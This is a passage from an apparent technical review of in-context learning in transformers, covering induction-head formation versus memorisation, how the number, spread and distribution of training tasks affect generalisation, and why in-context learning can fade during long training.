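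M<sub>2</sub> also begins by copying the previous state, but its first feedforward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, with no matching. This average is a task vector, a compact summary of which chain is running. The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. The first feedforward block is essential because attention alone can only add the two states of a pair together, and an average of such sums does not preserve which states were paired.

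In a network trained on 128 chains, they confirmed the task vector's role by taking it from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the network read a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state from the first chain's transition table. Further tests indicated that the vector encodes which training chain is likely to have produced the sequence, not the pair frequencies themselves, so it represents the result of task recognition.

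### A race at about 94 chains

Every run began in G<sub>1</sub>. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network then moved to M<sub>1</sub> and never formed an induction head, while with more it jumped to G<sub>2</sub>. Gibson and colleagues attribute this lower threshold to whether the network memorises the chains before an induction head can form. More chains take longer to memorise, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are.

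Either the memorising circuit or the circuit that learns from the prompt tends to dominate, because both contribute to the same prediction. If the network can shift weight between them, it gives more to whichever is currently more accurate. The other circuit then contributes less to the output, receives smaller corrections and learns even more slowly. An early advantage can therefore decide the result, even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a simplified model with a gate that shifts weight in this way.

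Nguyen and Reddy analysed the competition between memorising and learning from the prompt in a one-layer network, where the feedforward block memorises item-label pairs and the attention head copies the label from a matching item in the prompt. In their equations, the attention head develops at a speed proportional to the average probability that the feedforward block still gives to the wrong label. As the block memorises more, that probability shrinks and the head develops more slowly. The head never forms if the block memorises every pair first, but it always forms eventually if the block cannot memorise them all. The switch from memorising to learning from the prompt came at about 10,000 pairs. Near that number, some runs memorised and others learned from the prompt, and few fell in between.

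Gibson and colleagues found the same split when they trained 64 networks at 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some networks developed an induction head early, and the rest still had none after 50,000 steps.

They then changed the speeds directly. In one experiment, they cut the corrections to previous-state attention in the first layer to a tenth. This slowed the induction head without changing the network's architecture or how it computes any given output, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another, they sped up memorising by giving the second feedforward block the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first experiment is the cleaner test, because in the second the network no longer has to infer the chain, which makes memorising more accurate as well as faster.

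The first half of the induction head copies the previous state, and the second half, in the second layer, looks for matches among the copies, so each is of little use without the other. A rough calculation therefore suggests that a network in G<sub>1</sub> should develop neither. Gibson and colleagues did a more careful calculation, on a reduced model with eight parameters plus positional weights, and found two weak statistical biases that push the halves in the right direction. One arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little by itself. Once both halves are strong enough, each reinforces the other, so the head forms suddenly and the loss drops steeply.

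Scrambling the second-to-last state of each sequence removes this bias. With that change, previous-state attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicts how the time to form an induction head depends on sequence length. This prediction held for plain gradient descent with a simple position code but failed with rotary position encoding, which the main network uses, so the theory explains the cause of the jump better than its timing.

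### A storage limit near 7,000 chains

Winning the race does not make generalising permanent. Above 94 chains, the network stays in G<sub>2</sub> for a while, then goes on to store chains and ends up in M<sub>2</sub>. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay between the jump to G<sub>2</sub> and the moment when the training loss fell below what G<sub>2</sub> can achieve, which requires memorising. The delay followed

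$$\text{delay} \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 2, \quad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

where γ is unrelated to the constant in the loss-complexity formula. With an exponent of 2, halving the distance to the upper threshold *K*<sub>2</sub><sup>*</sup> makes the delay four times as long. At 3,500 chains the distance is 3,500, and at 6,300 it is 700, so the delay should be 25 times as long. Above the threshold, the network should never switch.

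The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a switch will never happen. A separate measurement gives it some support. With more than about 256 training chains, the networks memorised only some of them, and the share fell steadily as the number of chains rose. If that decline is extended in a straight line, the share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

To find out what limits storage, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the task recognition circuit that cannot form an induction head. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference to the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping. Removing a layer from the decoder, which turns a task vector into probabilities, lowered that number about tenfold. Lengthening the task vector raised it roughly exponentially until the vector had about 100 entries, the size of a chain's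 table. The network can therefore identify the chain fairly easily, but it is limited by how well it can store thousands of tables and retrieve the right one.

The minimal circuit can also carry out more than one strategy. When it was trained on very many chains and its task vector was long enough to hold a whole table, it stopped retrieving stored chains and computed nearly the same answer as G<sub>2</sub>. A network without an induction head can therefore still learn a new chain from its prompt, but it needs a larger hidden state and very diverse training.

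The regression threshold found by Raventós and colleagues is more like this upper limit than the lower one, because their models below the threshold also approached the generalising solution before moving away from it.

### A training run that can be solved exactly

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, gave up realism for a network whose entire training run has a formula. They used a single linear attention layer, similar to the one that Lu and colleagues analysed, on noiseless regression in *D* dimensions. For any given prompt, the layer's prediction is a weighted sum of numbers computed from the prompt, with *D*(*D* + 1) adjustable weights. The training loss is then quadratic in the weights, and gradient descent in very small steps splits into independent directions:

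$$z_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t} z_i(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the position of the weights along direction *i* at time *t*, Λ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature of the loss in that direction, and *b*<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the training labels pull the weights along it. The weights settle faster in directions with greater curvature. Bai and Huang used this solution to derive the exact training and test error at every moment for a particular finite training set, whereas Lu and colleagues had worked in the limit of very large networks and data sets.

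The solution shows that memorising arises when there is too little data to determine the weights. In a version with *D*<sup>2</sup> weights and no weight decay, training on *P* prompts, where *P* is below *D*<sup>2</sup>, leaves *D*<sup>2</sup> − *P* directions in which the weights can change without affecting the training error. The full model has 110 weights in ten dimensions. With 10 training prompts and a little weight decay, its training error fell nearly to zero while its test error rose. With 100 prompts, the test error fell steadily.

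In this mechanism, the network fits a few prompts with too many weights, without a race between circuits or a list of tasks. Every training prompt comes from a new task, so *P* is the number of both tasks and prompts, and the effects of task diversity and prompt quantity can't be separated in this model. As *P* rises, the gap between test error and training error falls sharply. Bai and Huang place the boundary between memorising and generalising roughly where the test error is six times the training error, and they note that it is not a phase transition in the strict physical sense.

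### Telling the accounts apart

In both the loss-complexity account and the circuit account, a model trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalises first and memorises later, the delay before memorising grows with the number of tasks, and a larger feedforward block favours memorising. The accounts differ on whether the order of events during training matters.

In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, η depends only on the losses, the complexities and the amount of training. Slowing the induction head changes neither the loss nor the complexity of any strategy, so with α, β and γ held fixed, the boundary should stay where it was. In the experiment of Gibson and colleagues, slowing the induction head doubled the boundary. The split between random seeds also fits the formula poorly, because the formula gives an even blend of the two strategies at the boundary, whereas the networks ended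 up with one or the other. Wurgaft and colleagues do say that the three constants depend on how the transformer learns, so they could refit them to the slowed networks, but the formula would then be fitted to the shift rather than predicting it.

The formula covers only two strategies, and the lower threshold involves a third, M<sub>1</sub>, so the comparison is not yet quite fair. The ideal M<sub>1</sub> predictor gets worse as the number of chains grows, because state frequencies alone can't tell many chains apart, and eventually it does worse than G<sub>2</sub> even on the training chains. Loss alone could therefore cause such a switch. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to be straightforward to extend to all four strategies. A fair test would fit the extended formula to ordinary training runs on Markov chains, then use the same constants to predict the runs with the slowed induction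 head. If the formula failed to predict the doubling, the speed of learning would have to be part of the explanation.

The accounts differ about what happens when there are many chains, such as 10,000. The ideal M<sub>2</sub> predictor still beats the ideal G<sub>2</sub> predictor on the training chains there, so the loss-complexity formula implies that the network will switch to memorising after a very long but finite delay. On the storage account, a network of this size never switches. Longer training is a poor test, because a very long delay looks the same as a permanent one. A better test would give the second feedforward block the identity of each chain, as Gibson and colleagues did near the lower threshold, but with 10,000 chains. The network then doesn't have to recognise the chain, which speeds up memorising. If it still could not beat G<sub>2</sub> on its training chains, but a network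 with a deeper decoder could, the limit would be storage. If the original network could beat G<sub>2</sub>, the delay at high task counts would have more to do with the time it takes to learn to recognise so many chains.

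## Does it matter which tasks are in training, as well as how many?

Two training sets with the same number of tasks can cover very different ranges of tasks. In linear regression with three inputs, one set might contain the weight vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron around zero. Another might contain (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.1, 0), (1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 0.1). A model trained on the second set could do well by predicting roughly the value of the first input, but would then fail on a new task such as (−1, 0, 0).

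Raventós and colleagues drew all their tasks from one normal distribution, so increasing the number of tasks also improved their spread. Other researchers have since varied the spread separately from the number.

### Same number, different spread

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression tasks whose weight vectors all had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They took the training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the angle between the pole and the cap's edge from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere. They then tested the transformers on tasks all the way to the opposite pole.

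With caps narrower than about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. With wider caps they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had never seen a task. This shift came at about 135° when the labels were noisy. Neither the number of layers nor the number of dimensions changed the angle. A 120° cap covers three quarters of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% of it in ten, so the share of possible tasks in training can't determine where the shift happens.

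Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With 2,048 tasks, models trained on a narrow cap could handle new tasks only within that cap, while models trained on a wide cap could handle the whole sphere. The number of tasks still mattered, since models trained on a few tasks scattered over a wide cap did poorly even inside it. Specialising helped when prompts were short, where models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own cap.

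Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, ran an even smaller experiment. They trained a network on four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that they had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Four is the smallest number of tasks that allows this. The network became nearly perfect on new tasks and had not started to memorise the training tasks after a billion prompts. But only its output layer was trainable, and networks of this kind are slow to memorise anything.

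Turnbull and Simon's test on transformers is therefore more informative. They trained 12-layer models on sets of 256 tasks. Every set had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, and the sets differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur compared with a normal distribution. On an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. When they reduced the set's excess kurtosis to 0.3 of its original value, the model began memorising later. When they removed the excess kurtosis, the model kept generalising for the whole run.

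Turnbull and Simon explain this by writing the memorising predictor as a sum of simple and complicated terms. The simple terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and together they roughly reproduce ridge regression. The complicated terms, which networks learn later, depend on irregularities in the particular list of tasks, so a list with fewer irregularities gives a network less to memorise with. They conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are". That is too strong as a general rule, because their test tasks were also Gaussian and a random sample usually looks more Gaussian as it grows.

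### Measuring the match between training and test tasks

Letey and colleagues derived a measure of how well training tasks match test tasks. They used the linear attention layer that Lu and colleagues had analysed, but gave the training and test tasks separate covariance matrices, *C*<sub>train</sub> and *C*<sub>test</sub>, which record how much the tasks vary in each direction. In the limit of many dimensions *d*, the error on new tasks is

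$$\text{error} = e_{\text{scalar}} + \frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,K), \qquad K = qF + (q\tilde{\lambda} - \sigma^2)F'$$

The term *e*<sub>scalar</sub> does not depend on which directions the tasks vary in, so the second term measures the mismatch between training and test tasks. *F* describes how much of *C*<sub>train</sub> the layer can recover from a limited number of tasks at noise level σ, and *F*′ is its derivative with respect to σ. The numbers *q* and λ̃ account for limited training data. *K* gives each direction a weight, highest where the training tasks varied least, and the measure multiplies each weight by how much the test tasks vary in that direction.

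The price is easier to read when there are very many training tasks and more than *d*² training prompts. For a direction in which the training tasks have variance *c*, it becomes

$$K(c) = \frac{q}{c+\sigma} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{c+\sigma}\right)^2$$

The squared term arises because the layer shrinks its estimate in that direction, multiplying it by *c*/(*c* + σ). If the training tasks hardly varied there, an apparent effect was usually noise, so the layer learned to shrink it heavily. With σ = 0.5, the squared term is 0.06 for a direction with variance 1.5 and 0.69 for one with variance 0.1.

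Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention and tested it on a range of task distributions. The rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. A simpler measure, which multiplies *C*<sub>test</sub> by the inverse of *C*<sub>train</sub>, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from checking whether test tasks vary in the same directions as training tasks. Centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score, reached only 0.39. All of the test distributions varied along the same axes as the training distribution, so this was a fairly easy test of the measure.

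In the linear model, more training tasks could steadily raise the error when all the test tasks lay along a direction that was weak in training. This is probably because additional tasks make the layer rely more on the strong directions, so it picks up noise from the prompt in those directions and gains nothing in the weak one.

Letey and colleagues found that training on exactly the test distribution isn't always best. With few training tasks, it can help to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks use, so that the model learns those directions properly. The advantage fades as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration increases the error.

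### Heavy tails

A covariance matrix does not determine how often extreme tasks occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if values far from the centre are much more common than under a normal distribution. The standard example is Student's *t*-distribution, whose density far from zero falls as 1/|θ|<sup>ν+1</sup>, where θ is the task and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The tail is heavier when ν is lower, and the distribution becomes normal as ν goes to infinity.

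Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved that an ideal Bayesian predictor finds the right task at a speed that depends on how probable the task was in training. Their bound on the remaining error after a prompt of length *T* is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

where π(θ*) is the training density at the true task. For a one-dimensional task at θ* = 10, and leaving out constants, the logarithm is 50 under a standard normal distribution and about 9 under a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The normal prior therefore needs a prompt more than five times as long for the same guarantee.

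Heavy tails are a disadvantage when there are few training tasks. A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution depends a lot on which extreme values it happens to include, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. Azizian and Hasan proved a second bound on the gap between training error and error on new prompts, and this bound gets worse as the tail gets heavier.

To test the trade-off, they trained transformers on linear regression with weights drawn from either a normal distribution or heavy-tailed *t*-distributions of equal variance, then shifted the test tasks away from zero. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution worked best for small shifts and the *t*-distributions worked best for large ones. With few training tasks, the *t*-distributions lost their advantage. Heavy tails also helped under large shifts when the models predicted an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck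 process, a random path that keeps drifting back towards a mean.

They also examined random processes with long memory, where early values keep influencing later ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process with the longest memory but hardly changed it for the one with the shortest. All of these tasks are numerical, and the theorems give only upper limits on error, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

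### Several families at once

Diversity can also mean different kinds of task, such as linear and quadratic regression. Mixing them changes how long a small transformer stays on the loss plateau before it starts to learn from the prompt. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (2024), Kim, Kwon and colleagues trained transformers on every combination of six task families and recorded when each plateau ended. In sparse parity, one of the six, the label is the product of a few hidden inputs, each +1 or −1.

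| Families trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity (2 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 steps | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six families only a sixth of the prompts were linear regression. The model therefore needed less than a hundredth as many regression prompts to leave that plateau as it did when training on regression alone. Kirsch and colleagues found the opposite effect, but their extra tasks were all scrambled versions of the same digits.

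On the plateau, the models had already learned to recognise which family a prompt came from. They gave the best single answer for that family and did not use the demonstrations to find the particular function. Kim and colleagues suggest that the families share some structure that is hard to learn, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier. In support of this, a model that had escaped the plateau on one family learned another family faster.

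The shared structure is still unclear. Training first on a retrieval task that an induction head can solve did not shorten the later plateaus much. Regbench, a task built from the output of random automata, was an exception to the general pattern. Mixing it in shortened the other families' plateaus but not its own.

### Shared directions and tasks of zero probability

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the shared-structure idea precise for a single linear attention layer. It uses two families of regression tasks. Each family's weights vary only within a subspace (a limited set of directions), and the two subspaces share some directions. The paper compares this mixture with a single family that covers all the directions.

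The training signal is twice as strong along the shared directions, because both families use them, so the layer learns those first. A single number in the layer scales its whole output, and by then that number has grown large, which lets the layer learn the remaining directions quickly. If *s* is the share of each family's directions that the other also has, the main part of the training time changes by a factor of about

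$$\frac{1+s}{1+\sqrt{s}}$$

With no shared directions, the factor is 1 and mixing brings no gain. The factor is lowest when *s* is about 0.17, where mixing shortens the time by roughly 17%. The derivation assumes very small starting weights, very long prompts and a particular relation between how fast the shared and separate directions grow. A GPT-2-style transformer trained on both ordinary regression and a version of it with half the regression weights set to zero also learned the shared part first. But Kim and colleagues saw the plateau for linear regression shrink by 95%, so this mechanism can account for only a small part of their effect.

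Kwon and colleagues also asked what the trained layer can do with tasks that had zero probability in training. Suppose half the training tasks vary only in one group of directions and the rest only in another group, with no overlap. A task that combines both groups never occurs. Even so, they proved that with very long prompts the layer's error on such tasks falls to the level of the label noise. If the test tasks are tilted by an angle θ out of the *q* directions that training covered, the error is instead

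$$q \sin^2\theta + \text{noise variance}$$

With ten directions and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°. At 90°, the model does no better than if it always answered zero. Longer prompts don't reduce these errors. GPT-2-style models showed the same contrast.

This success seems to conflict with the Bayesian account, since a Bayesian predictor can never infer a task to which its prior gives zero probability. An ideal Bayesian predictor would learn that each task belongs to one group or the other. A linear layer can't represent that rule because its weights capture only which directions occur, so its limited expressive power partly explains why it generalises. A GPT-2-style model could probably represent the rule, so its success may depend on stopping training before it learns the rule.

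### Failures outside the training families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) got a less encouraging result. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion numerical prompts. When the training data mixed dense linear functions with sparse ones, in which only 2 of 20 coefficients are non-zero, the model handled each family almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. A model trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones.

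They then trained a model on straight lines and sine-like waves. The model could fit either, but its predictions were erratic on weighted sums of a line and a wave when both contributed substantially. Most of the training waves had frequencies near 1. The model handled somewhat unusual frequencies but failed on extreme ones, which were rare, making up about 100 of the billion prompts.

Kwon and colleagues, in contrast, trained a transformer on three fixed cosine waves, with each prompt using one wave, and it could then fit sums of them. With fixed waves, the model only has to estimate how large each one is. Yadlowsky and colleagues used waves that varied in frequency, so a model given the sum of a line and a wave has to work out the wave's frequency while separating it from the line. Their model also trained on about 80 times as many prompts, which may have made it more specialised. Neither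 group ran an experiment to tell these explanations apart.

### What diversity has to mean

A transformer can fail on test tasks even when its training tasks span every direction that the test tasks use. Tasks within a 15° cap together span all ten dimensions, and sparse functions span all twenty. Given long enough prompts, a linear attention layer trained on either set could handle any linear task. The transformers trained by Goddard and colleagues and by Yadlowsky and colleagues could not, because they were flexible enough to learn a narrower rule that fitted their training tasks.

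For diversity to help such a model with new tasks, the training tasks must vary in the directions that the new ones need and be spread widely enough that a narrow rule doesn't fit them well. Diversity in this sense therefore depends on the test tasks too. Faster training instead requires the families to have something difficult in common. Counting tasks is a good substitute for checking these conditions only in experiments like that of Raventós and colleagues, where every additional task comes from the same distribution as the test tasks.

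## Which patterns in the training data favour learning from context, and does the ability last?

In the experiments so far, a model needed the demonstrations to identify the task. In ordinary text, however, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, so a model could store those meanings in its weights and ignore the context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why models trained on such data learn from context at all. They trained small transformers on sequences that a model could solve using either its weights or the context, and varied the patterns in the data.

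### Images with fixed labels

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and ended with a query image. The labels were numbers, and each character normally kept the same number throughout training.

In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight demonstrations, so the model could either copy the label from them or recall it from its weights. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most frequent label wouldn't work. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random and rarely included the query's, so the model usually had to rely on its weights.

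Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested in-context and in-weights learning separately, because accuracy on bursty sequences doesn't show which one a model uses. The in-context test used two characters that the model had never seen, with four drawings of each. The researchers randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1 for each sequence. Only those two labels counted as answers, so chance accuracy was 50%. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the demonstrations. Chance accuracy on this test was usually 1 in 1,600.

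### What each property does

Burstiness and a larger number of characters both improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context accuracy rose as the number of characters went from 100 to 1,600, and rose again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and mirroring the images. The rarity of each character in a larger set doesn't fully explain the slower memorising, because even after the same number of exposures per character, the model trained on 1,600 characters had memorised less than one trained on fewer.

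Learning from context also improved when a character's label varied between sequences. Stephanie Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels and used one, picked at random, throughout each sequence. Similarly, the word "bank" has several meanings but usually keeps one within a document. The weights can then store only the possible labels, so the model needs the demonstrations to tell which one applies. Using 20 different drawings of each character instead of a single image also helped. This surprised the experimenters, because varied drawings also make it harder to match a character to the demonstrations. However, the variation interfered with memorising more than with matching.

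All of these changes strengthened one kind of learning at the expense of the other. The two coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of an item depends on its rank in order of frequency:

$$p(\text{rank } r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

A higher exponent α means more skew. With α = 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common, and any ten make up 0.08% of draws. The ten most common make up 29% of draws with α = 1 and 94% with α = 2. At α = 1, memorising those ten helps the model, but the other 71% of draws are spread over 12,790 characters, each too rare to memorise, so the model still needs the context. At α = 2, rare characters are drawn too seldom to push the model to use the context. In the experiment, only α = 1 produced both high in-context accuracy and high in-weights accuracy on the ten most common characters.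 In-weights accuracy on the other characters stayed at chance.

The distribution of word frequencies in natural languages also has an exponent of about 1. This match is suggestive, but the best exponent may depend on the training set-up. The α = 1 models did worse on the in-context test when they could answer with any label, because they often chose one that was not in the sequence.

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar combination in language models trained on controlled text. The models used both stored knowledge and context robustly only when the training text combined repetition within documents, some inconsistency within documents and a skewed frequency of facts. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea of burstiness to real language tasks, where demonstrations can be more or less similar to the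 query. It reports that demonstrations must also differ from one another, or the model learns to copy labels indiscriminately. The second repeated character in the Omniglot sequences provides some of this contrast.

Architecture also mattered, as LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of similar size never did better than chance on the in-context test. But Bryan Chan and colleagues later saw in-context learning in a recurrent network on an easier task with one demonstration.

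### The ability can fade

Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million. They made every sequence bursty, so the context always contained the answer. In-context accuracy peaked and then sank back towards chance while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline. The Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues also moved from learning chains from the context to retrieving stored ones, but the stored chains gave clearly better predictions. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the network could label every training sequence correctly either from the context or from stored labels.

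Singh, Chan and colleagues then varied the model and the data, with two random seeds for each setting.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider hidden state | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters (up to 12,800) | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later peak, slow decline |
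| Zipf exponent of 2 | Never appears |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | No decline in the runs tested |

L2 regularisation keeps the weights small, much as weight decay does. It was the only change in the table that seemed to prevent in-context learning from fading rather than delay it, and it made in-weights learning fade instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again. Applying the penalty to only the feedforward layers or only the image encoder also helped, but applying it to only the attention layers did not. Earlier research had located stored associations in the feedforward layers, so the penalty probably works by limiting in-weights learning.

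Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that models stop learning from context, even when doing so already gives the right answers, because attention cannot focus perfectly. If attention puts 98% of its weight on the correct label and the rest on others, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, for a loss of −ln 0.98 = 0.02. A stored association that reaches 0.999 has a loss of 0.001. Both methods always give the right answer, but training still favours the stored association because its loss is lower.

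### The replacement shares a circuit with in-context learning

As in-context learning faded, accuracy on the in-weights test rose only very slowly, which didn't fit a simple switch to in-weights learning. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) identified what the model was doing instead, using a two-layer transformer with only attention layers and two demonstrations per sequence.

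Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y had 25. A test sequence swaps them, pairing X with 25 and Y with 24, and then asks about X. In the middle of training, the model answers 25, following the demonstration. Late in training, it answers 24, but only if 24 appears somewhere in the sequence. The late model scored 98.7% when the label from training was present but paired with the wrong character, and little better than chance when that label was absent. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the model uses associations stored in its weights to choose among the labels shown in the context.

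In both strategies, the second layer attends to one of the labels and copies it to the output. The strategies differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, the two layers form an induction head, in which the first layer copies information about each image into the position of the label that follows. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, so a label's position no longer carries information about the image before it. The second layer then picks the label that the weights associate with the query. When the experimenters put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, it hardly changed the behaviour of versions saved after in-context learning had appeared.

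The shared layer also helps in-context learning to form. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a fresh network went a long time without improving. It learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run and froze that layer. Because the ordinary run had gone through a phase of in-context learning that might have shaped the layer, they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy. Only layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences allowed in-context learning.

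In-context learning therefore appears because it is quick to form once the slower strategy has built part of the circuit. If the slower strategy is already complete, in-context learning never appears, even when the network switches to bursty data. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and summarise it in a small model with the loss

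$$\text{loss} = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \lVert d\rVert^2$$

*L*<sub>context</sub> and *L*<sub>hybrid</sub> measure how far each strategy is from complete. The vectors *a* and *d* represent the first-layer parts used by in-context learning and the hybrid strategy, respectively. Both strategies also depend on two shared vectors, which represent the second layer. The last term, the competition term, penalises having *a* and *d* together, and its strength is set by α (here unrelated to the Zipf exponent). In simulations, *d* has more entries than *a* and so takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore comes first, but when *L*<sub>context</sub> reaches zero, a loss of μ*L*<sub>hybrid</sub> remains. This loss keeps *d* growing, and the competition term then drives *a* back to zero.

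If μ is zero, the faster strategy wins permanently. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues created this condition in a real network by making the matching demonstration the same drawing as the query. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer with eight demonstrations. This supports the idea that imperfect matching causes the fading. It is also compatible with the benefit of varied drawings, because each character still had 20 drawings across the training data, which made it hard to memorise, while within a sequence the model only had to find an exact copy.

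### Choosing the source with the lower error

Bryan Chan and colleagues offer a more general account of which strategy wins. Their model contains an in-weights predictor *g*, which sees only the query *x*, and an in-context predictor *h*, which averages the labels in the prompt and gives more weight to similar inputs. A gate α, now a number between 0 and 1, combines them:

$$f = \alpha\, g(x) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{prompt}), \qquad \alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ has the lower expected error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

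The gate can take a different value for each input. The model has no access to expected errors during training, but Bryan Chan and colleagues proved that a gate trained by standard gradient methods comes close, on average, to the choice based on those errors.

Suppose there are two labels, and each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The prompt contains one demonstration of the query's input. Copying the demonstration's label fails when exactly one of that label and the query's label is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The in-weights predictor answers with the most common label for that input in its training data, or guesses if there is none.

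| Times the input occurred in training | Error from weights | Error from context | Gate chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | context |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | either |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | weights |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.18 | weights |
| Very many | 0.10 | 0.18 | weights |

A real network needs far more than three exposures to memorise an input, but it goes through the same stages in the same order. Rare inputs stay near the top of the table and common ones move to the bottom, so a Zipfian distribution produces both kinds of learning. Further training moves every input down, and in-context learning fades. It lasts if labels are assigned at random for each sequence but stay fixed within it. The demonstration and the query then share a label, so copying is always right, while predictions from the weights are still wrong at least 10% of the time. The gate therefore selects context permanently.

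Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the account by training two-layer transformers on five common classes, which made up 90% of the data, and five rare ones. As the training set grew, in-context learning disappeared sooner for the common classes. In-context learning persisted when they added enough noise to the inputs to make memorising unreliable.

But the theory doesn't explain why the transformer lost in-context learning on Omniglot with very noisy images, even though a network trained to rely on its weights never became more accurate than one trained to use the context. It also gives no clear prediction when both predictors can reach zero error. In one such experiment in-context learning survived millions of steps, and in another it weakened without disappearing. Because the theory treats the two predictors as separate, it also can't account for how one strategy helps the other in the experiments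 by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues.

### Has anyone seen fading in large language models?

The evidence that in-context learning fades in large language models is thin, because Singh, Chan and colleagues trained only small transformers. When they replaced the images with token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) from the LLaMA models, in-context learning faded even sooner. They suggest that the large vocabulary and Zipfian frequencies of real text may delay fading in language models.

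The most direct check suggests that the ability lasts. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, using versions saved at 17 points in pre-training. Few-shot accuracy fluctuated but was best at the end. However, this test used correct labels, which reward task recognition as well as task learning. The researchers also measured recognition separately with random labels, and learning with meaningless symbols. The two abilities often moved in opposite directions and usually peaked at different times, so better recognition could hide a late decline in task learning.

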